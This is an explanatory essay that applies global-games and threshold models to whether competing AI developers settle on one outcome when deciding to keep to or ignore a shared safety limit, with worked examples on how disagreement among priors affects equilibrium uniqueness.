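# Does disagreement among AI developers about catastrophic risk make a shared safety threshold easier or harder to pin down?

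## The developers' game and the standard argument for a single outcome

A shared safety threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that competing developers would all agree not to cross. For example, they might agree not to train a stronger model once a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous capabilities. A developer that stops alone loses ground in the market and does little to lower the danger, but it loses far less if its rivals stop too. This makes the choice a coordination problem. In the same circumstances, developers might all hold back because each expects the others to, or all race because each expects the others to race.

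The theory of global games studies when this kind of indeterminacy disappears. It began with *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), which analysed games in which chance picks the payoffs and each player observes them with some error. The paper showed that in games with two players and two choices, as the error shrinks towards zero, reasoning alone leaves the players with one outcome. Economists have since applied the idea to currency crises, bank runs and the pricing of risky debt. Most of that work assumes that the players start from identical beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. AI developers, however, openly hold different views of the danger before any new evidence comes in, and it is not obvious that such disagreement has the same effect as errors in private evidence.

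Even if a game has only one possible outcome, that outcome may be a race to disaster, and an outsider who knows it is unique may still be unable to say what it is.

### Hold or Race

Suppose that each of several developers chooses between Hold, which means keeping to the common safety limit, and Race, which means ignoring it. Let θ, called the fundamental, stand for what restraint is worth to a developer given the danger. The gain from choosing Hold over Race is

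θ + (share of the other developers who hold) − 1.

If every rival holds, the gain is θ. If every rival races, it is θ − 1, so being left alone in one's restraint costs one full unit. With two developers, and with the payoff from racing set at zero, one developer's payoffs look like this:

| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds | θ | θ − 1 |
| Developer races | 0 | 0 |

Economists have studied this game in other settings. In *Global Games*, a survey of the field, Morris and Shin (2000) present it as a decision by firms whether to invest, and credit the example to van Damme and Carlsson. In *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, Morris and Shin (2001) use the same payoffs, but the players are bank depositors, and holding means leaving their money in the bank.

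When everyone knows θ exactly, a developer gains from holding if θ is above 1, even when all its rivals race, and from racing if θ is below 0, even when all its rivals hold. These two ranges are called dominance regions because one choice is better whatever the others do. Between 0 and 1, the better choice depends on what the others do. At θ = 0.6, holding gains 0.6 if all the others hold, loses 0.4 if they all race, and breaks even if 40 per cent of them hold. "Everyone holds" and "everyone races" are therefore both equilibria, meaning that no developer would do better by changing only its own choice.

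An observer who knows θ still cannot predict which of the two outcomes will occur, or when one will give way to the other. Morris and Shin (1998) made this criticism of earlier accounts of currency crises in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*. By most accounts, Europe's system of linked exchange rates had been "ripe" for a speculative attack for at least two years before the crisis of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own. A theory that only lists the possible outcomes cannot explain why the attacks came when they did. It also gives poor guidance on policy. For example, if θ is known to all, a fine of 0.2 on any developer that races moves the range of θ in which both outcomes are possible from between 0 and 1 to between −0.2 and 0.8. At θ = 0.4, both outcomes are possible with or without the fine.

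This game involves two different thresholds. The safety limit is a threshold, such as a capability score, that the developers have agreed not to pass. The cutoff is the estimate of θ above which a developer holds in a given equilibrium. Global-game theory determines the cutoff and treats the safety limit as fixed. Negotiators could specify the limit precisely and still not know whether any developer would keep to it. Changing the limit affects the game only through θ, since a stricter limit requires developers to give up more and may also avert more harm.

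### What each developer knows

In their 2001 paper, Morris and Shin trace the indeterminacy to two simplifying assumptions: that the fundamentals are common knowledge, and that in equilibrium each player is certain what the others will do. Common knowledge is a strong condition because everyone must know the fact, know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A small error in what each player sees is enough to destroy it.

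In the developers' game, a prior is what a developer believes about θ before seeing new evidence. It is usually a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and precision α_p. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high precision means a confident belief. A private signal is evidence about θ that only one developer sees, such as the result of an unpublished internal test. It equals the true θ plus a random error, and its precision is α_x. A public signal, with precision α_z, is evidence that every developer sees and knows the others see, such as a published evaluation. Under the common-prior assumption, every developer has the same μ and α_p, so any difference between their current views must come from private signals.

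A developer combines what it has by taking a weighted average. Its estimate of θ after seeing the private signal x is

(α_p μ + α_x x) / (α_p + α_x).

With μ = 0.5, α_p = 4 and α_x = 1, a developer whose internal test gives x = 1 raises its estimate only from 0.5 to 0.6, because the prior has four times the weight of the test. A public signal enters every developer's average in the same way, and under a common prior it has the same effect as a more precise prior.

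Even a small error in developers' signals can break common knowledge. In their currency paper, Morris and Shin let each signal miss the truth by at most a small amount ε. A developer that sees a signal of at least ε knows that θ is not below 0. To know that all its rivals know this too, it needs a signal of at least 3ε, since a rival's signal can be up to 2ε below its own. Each further layer of "everyone knows" adds another 2ε. If ε is 0.01 and every developer sees 0.2, the first ten layers hold but the eleventh fails. Every developer is then sure that θ is outside the region where racing is the dominant choice, but this is not common knowledge.

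### How the reasoning spreads inward

The argument that van Damme and Carlsson introduced shows why even the eleventh layer of somebody's beliefs matters. In the version in Morris and Shin's survey, the prior is flat, with every value of θ equally likely, and the errors in the private signals are normal with standard deviation σ. A developer that sees the signal x then expects θ to be x. It also expects a rival's signal to lie around x, with standard deviation √2·σ, because two independent errors separate the two signals.

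Developers with signals below 0 race, and developers with signals above 1 hold. No assumption about rivals goes into this, only the dominance regions.

Suppose σ = 0.1 and a developer's signal is 0.05. Its own estimate is just inside the range where Hold might be the better choice. But it knows that any rival with a signal below 0 will race, and it gives each rival about a 36 per cent chance of having a signal that low. Even if every rival with a signal above 0 holds, it can expect no more than about 64 per cent of its rivals to hold. Its gain from holding is then at most 0.05 + 0.64 − 1, or about −0.31, so it races. The same calculation favours racing for every signal up to about 0.148.

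Every developer can work this out about every other. So each now knows that rivals with signals below 0.148 will race, and this makes holding a losing choice for somebody at 0.2, who had no reason to rule it out a moment ago. In general, if rivals hold only above some value k, a developer's best reply is to hold only above the value x that solves

x = Φ((k − x) / (√2·σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the right-hand side is the chance that a given rival races. The same reasoning runs downward from the upper dominance region: a developer just below 1 knows that many of its rivals are above 1 and will hold for certain, so it holds too. Solving the equation again and again for σ = 0.1 gives this sequence:

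| Round of reasoning | Every developer races below | Every developer holds above |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance regions only | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 4 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| 5 | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two columns converge to 1/2. This procedure, called iterated deletion of dominated strategies, removes every plan that could not be a best reply to any remaining plan, and repeats until no more can be removed. The only plan left in this game is to hold when the signal is above 1/2 and race when it is below, so there is no longer a range in which more than one outcome is possible.

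Smaller errors slow the procedure down without changing where it ends. With σ = 0.01, the first round reaches only about 0.027, so it takes many more rounds to reach one half. Morris and Shin speak of a "grain of doubt" with large consequences. A developer with a signal of 0.4 may be practically certain that no rival has a signal below 0. It still races because of what rivals with slightly lower signals will do, and they race because of rivals with signals slightly lower than theirs, and so on down to developers with signals below 0, who would race regardless.

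The procedure depends on both dominance regions, and for AI the upper one is open to doubt. It requires some possible state of the world, however unlikely, in which a developer would stop even if every rival raced on. Someone could object that no such state exists, because stopping alone achieves nothing if the rivals' systems are going to cause the catastrophe anyway. If all the developers are sure of that, and sure that the others are sure, the argument in the right-hand column of the table cannot begin, and "everyone races" remains an equilibrium at every signal. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, found a similar effect when the same players can attack a regime repeatedly. Once the regime has survived an attack, everyone is certain that it is not hopelessly weak. Attacking is then never again a dominant choice for any player, and there is always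 an equilibrium in which nobody attacks.

The argument also assumes that holding becomes more attractive as more rivals hold. This is true by definition for developers that would each keep to a limit if enough others did, but a firm might instead see its rivals' restraint as the best time to pull ahead, and then the argument fails. Morris and Shin show that the assumption can be relaxed in places but must hold near the cutoff. Otherwise, for some pattern of errors, the usual cutoff plan is not an equilibrium.

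### Why the cutoff lies at one half

The number in the last row of the table comes from the choice facing a developer whose signal falls exactly on the cutoff. This developer can't tell whether its error was higher or lower than its rivals', so it thinks each rival is equally likely to have seen a higher or a lower signal, and it expects half of them to hold. Its gain from holding is therefore θ + 1/2 − 1, which is zero at θ = 1/2. Morris and Shin prove the stronger result that, in a large group, a developer at the cutoff regards every share of holding rivals, from none to all, as equally likely. They call this belief Laplacian, after the mathematician Laplace, who recommended equal odds when there is no reason to prefer one possibility to another.

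Developers therefore don't need to perform the endless rounds of reasoning. A developer could estimate θ from its signal, assume that every possible share of rivals that hold is equally likely, and pick the better choice. That assumption is false away from the cutoff, since a developer at 0.8 has good grounds for expecting most of its rivals to hold, but it still leads to the same choice as in the equilibrium.

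The surviving outcome is also the one John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called risk-dominant. In a game with two players in identical positions, this is the outcome each would aim for if it thought the other equally likely to choose either action. At θ = 0.6, a developer with that belief expects an average of 0.1 from holding (0.6 half the time and −0.4 the other half) and zero from racing. So Hold is risk-dominant at θ = 0.6, and by the same calculation Race is risk-dominant at θ = 0.4.

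Van Damme and Carlsson's theorem also covers two players whose payoffs differ. Yildiz, in *Global Games*, lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the general test: an outcome is risk-dominant if the levels of confidence each player needs in the other before joining in sum to less than one. Suppose restraint is worth 0.7 to one developer and 0.4 to another, and both know it almost exactly. The first must be 30 per cent confident that its rival will show restraint, and the second 60 per cent. These sum to 0.9, so both restrain themselves, including the second, which would have raced against a copy of itself. The developers in this example differ only in their payoffs. The theorem does not cover developers with different priors about the same danger.

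Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that with more players and more choices, a single outcome still survives as the errors vanish, provided that each player's incentive to do more rises with what the others do. But which outcome survives may depend on the exact shape of the errors, except in the game with two choices and identical payoffs.

The risk-dominant action need not be the best one for the group. If all the developers hold, each gets θ, and if all race, each gets zero, so they would all be better off holding whenever θ is above 0. In equilibrium, however, they hold only when θ is above 1/2. When θ is between 0 and 1/2, the unique outcome is therefore a race that every developer would prefer to avoid, and Morris and Shin draw "strong negative conclusions" about efficiency from their result. But a single cutoff also gives policy a predictable effect. The fine of 0.2, which did not determine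 the outcome when θ was common knowledge, now moves the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3, so at θ = 0.4 the developers hold instead of racing.

Morris and Shin, drawing on work by Sandeep Baliga and Morris, consider whether two players could simply tell each other what they have seen. They add a small benefit δ that a player receives whenever the other one holds, regardless of its own choice. If δ is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which both report their signals truthfully and reach the best joint outcome. If δ is positive, each would like to persuade the other to hold even while planning to race, so they can't be relied on to be fully honest, although vaguer messages may still help somewhat. For AI developers, δ seems to be positive. A firm that races is both safer and further ahead when its rivals hold, so its assurances about its own evidence deserve some suspicion.

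The result can be unpredictable even when the plan is unique. In a very large group, anyone who knew θ and σ could compute the share that holds, which is Φ((θ − 1/2)/σ). With σ = 0.1, about 84 per cent hold at θ = 0.6 and about 16 per cent at θ = 0.4. With only five developers and the same σ, each holds with probability 0.84 at θ = 0.6, independently of the others, so the chance that all five hold is about 42 per cent.

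Evidence from real crises is suggestive at best. Gary Gorton's study of American bank panics between 1863 and 1914, which Morris and Shin discuss in their 2001 paper, linked the panics to moments when the perceived risk of deposits passed some threshold. A unique cutoff would produce this pattern, but Morris and Shin concede that a theory of multiple equilibria could also match it with suitably chosen assumptions about what shifts people's moods.

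### How precise the private evidence must be

The argument so far has relied heavily on the flat prior, which ensured that a developer at the cutoff had no idea where it stood relative to the others. With a prior that isn't flat, the developer has some idea of its position. This effect is easiest to see in a game of regime change, in which the outcome is all or nothing.

Suppose a regime of mutual restraint collapses once the share of developers who race exceeds θ. A developer that holds gets 0. One that races gets 1 − c if the regime collapses and −c if it survives, where c, between 0 and 1, is the penalty for racing. Racing is therefore the better choice if the chance of collapse is greater than c. As before, Hold dominates when θ is above 1, and Race dominates when θ is below 0. When θ is between 0 and 1 and is common knowledge, both outcomes are possible.

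This game has the same structure as the currency game that Morris and Shin studied in 1998, with speculators in place of developers and an exchange-rate peg in place of the regime. They divided the fundamentals into a zone where the peg falls on its own, a zone where attacking it is never profitable, and a middle zone where it is "ripe for attack". They proved that small errors in speculators' private signals leave a single critical value below which the government abandons the peg. Their formula for that value was wrong because it assumed that the speculator at the cutoff thinks the peg equally likely to fall or survive. Frank Heinemann found the mistake, and Morris and Shin correct it in their survey. That speculator actually considers every share of others attacking equally likely, and the chance of a fall is the chance that this share reaches the critical mass. In the developers' version,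 with very precise private signals, the chance that the share of racers exceeds θ is 1 − θ at the cutoff. Setting this equal to c gives a critical value of θ* = 1 − c, so if a developer must give up 0.8 instead of 0.5 to break ranks, restraint survives down to 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Now give all the developers the same normal prior, with mean μ and precision α_p. An equilibrium consists of a cutoff ψ* for developers' estimates and a critical value θ* for the regime, and the two must fit together. A developer whose estimate is exactly ψ* must be indifferent, which means that it puts the chance of collapse at c:

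Φ(√(α_x + α_p) · (θ* − ψ*)) = c.

And when the truth is exactly θ*, the share of developers with estimates below ψ*, all of whom race, must be just θ*. Solving the indifference condition for ψ* and substituting it into this requirement leaves one equation:

θ* = Φ([α_p(θ* − μ) − √(α_x + α_p) · Φ⁻¹(c)] / √α_x).

The left side rises with θ* at a slope of 1. The right side is an S-shaped curve, and at its steepest its slope is α_p/√α_x times 1/√(2π), the height of the normal bell curve at its centre. If the curve is never steeper than the line, the two cross exactly once. If it is steeper somewhere, they can cross three times. So the equilibrium is unique for every value of μ and c if and only if

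√α_x / α_p ≥ 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Kuhle (2013) writes the condition in this form in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* before letting the priors differ. Morris and Shin (2005) state it as α_p² ≤ 2π·α_x in *Endogenous Public Signals and Coordination* and trace it to their earlier work on the price of debt.

If α_p = 4 and α_x = 1, the ratio is 1/4 = 0.25, which is below 0.399, so the condition for uniqueness fails. With μ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the equation has solutions at θ* = 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97. In the equilibrium at 0.03, the regime of restraint survives unless θ is almost 0, and in the one at 0.97 it collapses unless θ is almost 1. At θ = 0.6, identical developers with identical evidence may end up in either of these equilibria. Even though the condition fails, multiple outcomes arise with these precisions and c = 0.5 only if μ lies between about 0.41 and 0.59, where the shared starting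 view is close to undecided.

The original game, with its gain of θ + share − 1, behaves in much the same way. Morris and Shin show that its equilibrium is unique for every prior mean if

α_p²(α_p + α_x) / [α_x(α_p + 2α_x)] ≤ 2π ≈ 6.28.

For α_p = 4 and α_x = 1, the left side is 13.3. If μ = 0.5, developers can then settle on any of three cutoffs, holding whenever their estimate exceeds 0.05, 0.5 (the earlier cutoff) or 0.95.

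When the shared prior is centred on 0.5 and everyone's private evidence is poor, a developer at the low cutoff, with an estimate of 0.05, concludes that it has probably drawn an unusually bad signal. It puts the chance that a given rival's estimate is higher than its own at about 95 per cent, so if rivals hold above 0.05, it expects about 95 per cent of them to hold. Its gain from holding is then 0.05 + 0.95 − 1, or zero, as a cutoff requires. A developer at 0.95 suspects that it has been too impressed by its own evidence, expects only 5 per cent of its rivals to hold, and is also indifferent. The cutoff was fixed at one half because developers did not know how their estimates ranked among their rivals', and a confident common prior lets them infer this.

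Greater scatter in developers' private findings therefore does not necessarily make their collective behaviour more determinate. When the findings contain no error, θ is common knowledge and both outcomes are possible, but a very small error leaves only one. As the error grows further, developers rely more on their shared prior, and multiple outcomes become possible again.

The private precision required also rises quickly with the precision of the prior, because the condition squares α_p. In the regime-change game, a prior precision of 4 requires a private precision of at least 2.55, which is still lower than the prior's. A prior precision of 10 requires about 16, and a prior precision of 100 requires about 1,600. Developers that already share a firm view of the danger would each need extremely precise private evidence for the standard argument to establish a single outcome.

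Even where the equilibrium is unique, it can depend on the shared prior. The cutoff of one half in the original game holds when private signals become very precise while the prior stays fixed. Yildiz lets both become precise together, at rates that preserve uniqueness, and finds that the cutoff can then take any value between 0 and 1, depending on the prior mean. In the case in his slides, the cutoff κ solves κ = Φ(κ − μ), where μ is the prior mean. A prior mean of 1/3 gives a cutoff of about 0.61, and a prior mean of −1 gives about 0.98. When developers share a prior view that restraint is worth little, each needs stronger private evidence to hold back than the danger alone would require, because it expects its rivals to have seen weaker evidence.

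## Many developers with openly different priors

A confident common prior undermines the standard argument because it lets developers infer how their own evidence compares with their rivals'. This inference changes when developers have different priors and know it. Kuhle worked out how many equilibria remain in that case. Earlier research on differing priors focused on the limit where private signals are almost perfect and priors lose their influence. Kuhle's result also covers players with poor private evidence or none.

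### A limit that needs enough adopters

Kuhle's game has the same payoffs as the regime-change game already described. A player who attacks the status quo loses c, and gains 1 if the share of players who attack exceeds the status quo's strength. The game has a continuum of players, meaning so many that no single player affects that share.

In the AI case, the status quo is an unrestrained race, and attacking it means adopting the safety limit. The strength of the status quo is the share of developers that must adopt the limit for it to take hold. Kuhle writes this share as θ, but θ already stands for the value of restraint here, so this report uses k. With k = 0.6 and c = 0.5, a developer that adopts the limit gains 0.5 if more than 60 per cent of developers adopt it, and loses 0.5 if fewer do.

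This reverses the labels of the earlier game, where restraint was the status quo and racing was the attack. So k equals one minus the earlier game's θ, and the cost of adopting equals one minus that game's penalty for racing.

Applying Kuhle's theorem to AI developers is strained in several ways. Its priors are beliefs about how many adopters a limit needs, rather than about how dangerous AI is. Two developers could fear AI equally and still disagree about whether a limit can work without, say, their cheapest competitor. Only the attackers profit from a currency attack, whereas a safety limit that takes hold also protects developers that never adopted it, so some may prefer to let others adopt it. The theorem also assumes a continuum of participants, in which no single one can decide the result, but there are so few leading developers that one of them could.

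Developer i begins with a normal prior about k, with mean μ_i and precision α_p. The prior means are normally distributed across developers, with mean μ̄ and standard deviation σ_μ, the prior dispersion. Everyone knows μ̄ and σ_μ. Kuhle compares this to a published range of exchange-rate forecasts or credit ratings. Investors can see how far the forecasters disagree, and the forecasters go on disagreeing. Similarly, a developer in the model doesn't change its estimate when it learns that a rival is more optimistic, because it treats the rival's prior as a different opinion rather than as evidence.

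Each developer then sees a private signal of the true k, with precision α_x, and combines it with its own prior in the same weighted average as before.

### Deriving the bound

Kuhle looks for equilibria in which each developer adopts the limit if its estimate of k is below a cutoff ψ*, and the limit takes hold if the true k is below a critical value k*. Two conditions relate ψ* and k*.

The indifference condition has the same form as under a common prior. A developer whose estimate equals ψ* must assign probability c to the limit taking hold, which gives ψ* = k* − Φ⁻¹(c)/√(α_x + α_p). If c = 0.5, the last term is zero, and a developer adopts whenever its estimate is below k*.

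When the true k is exactly k*, the share of developers with estimates below ψ* must also be just enough, which means that it must equal k*. To compute this share, Kuhle needs to know how estimates vary across developers. Their average is (α_x k* + α_p μ̄)/(α_x + α_p). They scatter around it partly because the signals contain errors, which contribute α_x/(α_x + α_p)² to the variance, and partly because the priors differ, which contributes α_p²σ_μ²/(α_x + α_p)². The critical-mass condition is therefore

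Φ([(α_x + α_p)ψ* − α_x k* − α_p μ̄] / √(α_x + α_p²σ_μ²)) = k*.

Substituting the value of ψ* leaves one equation in k*:

k* = Φ([α_p(k* − μ̄) − √(α_x + α_p) · Φ⁻¹(c)] / √(α_x + α_p²σ_μ²)).

Under a common prior the denominator was √α_x, and everything else was the same. Disagreement enlarges the denominator and so flattens the S-shaped curve on the right. At its steepest, the curve now has a slope of α_p/√(α_x + α_p²σ_μ²) times 1/√(2π). As before, this slope must not exceed 1, so the equilibrium is unique for every value of μ̄ and c if and only if

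√(α_x/α_p² + σ_μ²) ≥ 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Setting σ_μ to zero gives back the common-prior condition, which failed for α_p = 4 and α_x = 1. Kuhle gives no numerical example, but solving his equation for those two precisions, with c = 0.5, shows what disagreement does:

| Prior dispersion σ_μ | Left side of the condition | Solutions for k* when μ̄ = 0.5 | Values of μ̄ that leave several equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
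| 0 | 0.250 | 0.03, 0.50, 0.97 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 0.20 | 0.320 | 0.11, 0.50, 0.89 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.391 | 0.36, 0.50, 0.64 | 0.499 to 0.501 |
| 0.32 | 0.406 | 0.50 | None |

A dispersion of 0.32 is enough for a unique equilibrium, but indeterminacy shrinks gradually as disagreement grows, and most of it is gone well short of Kuhle's bound. At 0.30 the uniqueness condition still fails, but multiple equilibria exist only if the average prior is within about 0.001 of one half, and even then the outcomes are much closer together than under a common prior.

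If σ_μ alone exceeds 0.399, the equilibrium is unique whatever the quality of the private evidence. Below that value, the developers' confidence in their priors still matters. At σ_μ = 0.32, raising α_p from 4 to 5 lowers the left side from 0.406 to 0.377, and several equilibria become possible again. According to Kuhle, this happens because a developer with more faith in its prior acts more predictably, so others can coordinate with it more easily.

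Errors in private signals and differences in priors both spread out the developers' estimates, but they have opposite effects on the number of equilibria. When developers share a prior, noisier tests make them rely more on it, so their estimates can move closer together even though their test results disagree more. With prior precision α_p = 4, for example, lowering test precision α_x from 1 to 0.25 reduces the standard deviation of their estimates from 0.20 to about 0.12. When priors differ, developers with noisy tests rely on different priors, and their estimates remain far apart.

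A unique equilibrium can also be very sensitive to the cost of adoption near the bound. With σ_μ = 0.32 and μ̄ = 0.5, raising that cost from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers k* from 0.50 to about 0.09. The limit then takes hold only if it needs less than about 9 per cent of the developers, rather than less than half. A forecaster doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the developers will play, but a small error in estimating the cost would still make the forecast badly wrong.

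### Why fewer moderates means fewer equilibria

Kuhle attributes his result to what he calls thinning out. Moderates base their choice on what others do, so more than one collective outcome is possible among them. As priors spread out, more developers strongly believe that the attack will succeed or that it will fail, and fewer moderates remain who might switch.

The mechanism is easier to follow in the original choice between Hold and Race if the developers receive no signals. Kuhle does not analyse that game, so the equation and figures below apply his reasoning to it. This version also fits AI better in one respect, because the priors are now about θ itself, the value of restraint given the danger, and developers do disagree about that.

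A developer with prior mean μ expects to gain μ + (share who hold) − 1 from holding. Higher priors favour holding, so suppose that every developer above some cutoff μ* holds and every developer below it races. Let F be the distribution of prior means, so that F(μ*) is the share of developers below the cutoff. The share who hold is then 1 − F(μ*), and a developer exactly at the cutoff gains μ* + 1 − F(μ*) − 1. For it to be indifferent, this must be zero:

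μ* = F(μ*).

Suppose F is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation σ_μ = 0.2. The equation then has three solutions, at about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993, where 99, 50 and 1 per cent of developers hold, respectively. If σ_μ is 0.5, the only solution is 0.5, and half of them hold.

The bound of 0.399 comes from counting the developers who hold in one equilibrium and race in another. If the two equilibria have cutoffs a and b, with a < b, these are the developers with priors between a and b. Since F(a) = a and F(b) = b, their share of the population is exactly b − a, so the density of priors must average exactly 1 between the cutoffs. For example, with cutoffs of 0.007 and 0.993, about 98.6 per cent of developers must have priors in an interval of length 0.986. If the density is below 1 everywhere, there can't be two equilibria. A normal density peaks at 1/(σ_μ√(2π)), which is below 1 when σ_μ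 exceeds 0.399. The peak is about 2 at σ_μ = 0.2 and about 0.8 at σ_μ = 0.5.

This mechanism differs from the one in the standard global game, which relied on each developer being unsure how its estimate ranked among its rivals'. Here the priors are public, so a developer with a prior of 0.5 in this example knows that half of the others are more worried than it is and half are less. Disagreement can therefore produce a single outcome only by making enough developers' choices independent of what the others do, and a small amount of disagreement won't do that. At σ_μ = 0.5, about 32 per cent of developers have priors below 0 or above 1, and would race or hold whatever the others did.

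The single outcome is also sensitive to the average prior, as these solutions of μ* = F(μ*) show:

| Prior dispersion σ_μ | Share who hold when the mean prior is 0.5 | Share who hold when the mean prior is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99%, 50% or 1% | Over 99%, 29% or 3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 57% |

At σ_μ = 0.5, 77 per cent of developers hold after the mean moves from 0.5 to 0.6. Only 58 per cent would hold if developers ignored one another, and the other 19 percentage points come from developers who hold because more of their rivals do. This feedback remains even when only one outcome is possible, and it becomes weak only when disagreement is far larger than the bound.

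Without signals, developers' choices depend only on their opinions, so the true value of θ does not appear in μ* = F(μ*). With a mean prior of 0.5 and a dispersion of 0.5, half of the developers hold and half race, whether the danger is trivial or enormous. If one racing developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, this stable even split may be hardly safer than all of them racing.

### How a group gets from one outcome to another

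The sociologist Mark Granovetter reached the same equation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which models people deciding whether to join a riot, a strike or a migration. Each person's threshold is the proportion of the group that must join before they do. If a proportion r has joined, the proportion in the next period is the share of people whose thresholds are at or below r. In equilibrium, therefore, r = G(r), where G is the distribution of thresholds. In the developers' game, a developer with prior mean μ has a threshold of 1 − μ, so substituting r = 1 − μ* turns Granovetter's equation into μ* = F(μ*), where F is the distribution of prior means.

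Granovetter's version follows how people switch over time, which helps distinguish stable equilibria from unstable ones. In *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand*, Granovetter and Soong (1986) showed that an equilibrium is stable if the density of thresholds there is below 1. When the density is above 1, a small shift away from the equilibrium causes enough people to switch that the shift keeps growing. With a dispersion of 0.2, the middle equilibrium, where half of the developers hold, is unstable, so we would expect almost all of them to hold or almost all to race. With a dispersion of 0.5, the even split is stable.

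Granovetter and Soong applied this to a new product that people buy only if enough others do. As the price falls, sales rise gradually until the low-sales equilibrium disappears, and then they jump. The developers' game jumps in the same way when disagreement is small. Suppose σ_μ is 0.2, nearly everyone is racing, and the mean prior slowly rises from 0.5. Few developers switch to holding until the mean reaches about 0.645, when 12 per cent of them hold. Just beyond that point, the racing equilibrium disappears and nearly all of them hold. If concern then fades, they keep holding until the mean falls to about 0.355.

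A temporary payment can have a lasting effect on developers' choices, but only if their disagreement is narrow enough. Granovetter and Soong point out that a firm could cut its price briefly, push sales past the unstable equilibrium, and then restore the price without losing the new customers. Similarly, with σ_μ = 0.2 and a mean prior of 0.5, paying each developer 0.15 for holding would end the racing equilibrium, and about 99 per cent would still hold after the payments stopped. With σ_μ = 0.5 there is only one equilibrium, so a payment of 0.1 raises the share who hold from 50 to 77 per cent, but the share returns to 50 when the payments stop. Wide disagreement therefore makes the effect of a lasting policy easier to predict, but it also means that a temporary policy has no long-run effect.

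Where several outcomes are possible, what developers do is also poor evidence of what they believe. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes." At a dispersion of 0.2 and a mean of 0.5, an observer might see 99 per cent of developers racing and conclude that they think restraint is worthless, even though the same developers, with the same opinions, could just as well have been holding back.

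### Two camps

Kuhle describes the population that produces a unique equilibrium as polarised, with two large tails. His theorem assumes that prior means follow a normal distribution, and the standard deviation is a good guide to the number of moderates only while the distribution keeps that shape. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every deep division produces a unique equilibrium.

Suppose instead that half of the developers have priors very close to 0.1 and the other half very close to 0.9. The standard deviation is 0.4, slightly above Kuhle's bound, so a normal distribution with that dispersion would give a single equilibrium with or without signals. In the game without signals, however, these two camps have three stable equilibria:

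- If everyone holds, even a developer at 0.1 gains 0.1 from holding, so nobody leaves.
- If only the worried camp holds, its members gain 0.9 + 0.5 − 1, or 0.4, while a developer in the other camp would lose 0.4 by joining them.
- If everyone races, a developer at 0.9 would lose 0.1 by holding alone, so even the worried camp races.

Two unstable equilibria lie between these, with one of the camps divided. There are several equilibria because developers are packed so densely within each camp that the camp can move as a block. No developer is near the middle, but all are still inside the range from 0 to 1, where each one's choice depends on the others'.

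A few committed developers can undo this. If the priors within each camp are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 2 per cent of the less worried camp have priors below 0 and race whatever the others do. Their racing leads the developers with slightly higher priors to race too, and so on until the whole camp is racing. The reverse happens in the more worried camp, so the only equilibrium left has one camp holding and the other racing. But this depends on where the camps lie. If both move up by 0.1, to 0.2 and 1.0, everyone holding is again an equilibrium, alongside the even split.

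The standard deviation can also be misleading in the other direction. If priors are spread evenly from −0.1 to 1.1, their standard deviation is about 0.35, which is below Kuhle's bound, but the equilibrium is unique because the density is only 0.83 throughout. For priors about θ, without signals, the reliable test is whether the density exceeds 1 anywhere. If it does, there are multiple equilibria for some value of the mean. Otherwise, there is either one equilibrium or a continuous range of them.

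Ciccone and Costain (2004), in *On payoff heterogeneity in games with strategic complementarities*, raise this problem for economic models in which people have different payoffs. They compare a population spread evenly between 0 and 1 with one divided equally between the two endpoints. The divided population has the larger variance, but one could also call it less heterogeneous, because each person is identical to half of the others. They therefore measure homogeneity by the highest point of the density, which makes the divided population almost as homogeneous as possible.

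Priors spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a density of exactly 1, which is the borderline case. Granovetter's best-known example shows how sensitive this case is to small changes. He imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one person riots, even though an ordinary opinion survey would not distinguish the two crowds.

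Private evidence makes such gaps matter less. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that, in Granovetter's model, a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the collective outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group, and so more predictable. The errors in private signals do something similar in Kuhle's model. In a second derivation of his bound, he adds up the adopters separately for each prior mean and uses the normal distribution of prior means only in the last step. Leaving out that step gives a more general test, which Kuhle does not state. The test is whether the distribution of prior means, once blurred by a normal error with standard deviation √α_x/α_p, has a density above 1 at any point.

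For α_p = 4 and α_x = 1, the blur has a standard deviation of 0.25. Applied to two tight camps at 0.1 and 0.9, now taken as beliefs about k, it lowers the peak density to about 0.80, and the equilibrium is unique. A single camp with the same precisions has a peak of about 1.6 and fails the test. When developers form two equal camps that are far apart, each camp has half the density, so private evidence with a precision of about 0.64 is enough, compared with 2.55 when everyone shares one prior. But unlike a wide normal spread, the division into camps can't replace private evidence.

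### Opinions that act like payoffs

Openly different priors have much the same effect in these games as known differences in payoffs. Suppose all developers agreed on the danger, but developer i would gain μ_i from holding if everyone held, perhaps because its customers reward caution or it has little market share to lose. Its gain from holding would again be μ_i + (share who hold) − 1. The cutoff equation and every equilibrium would be the same, so someone who saw only the developers' choices could not tell whether they disagreed about the danger or had different amounts at stake.

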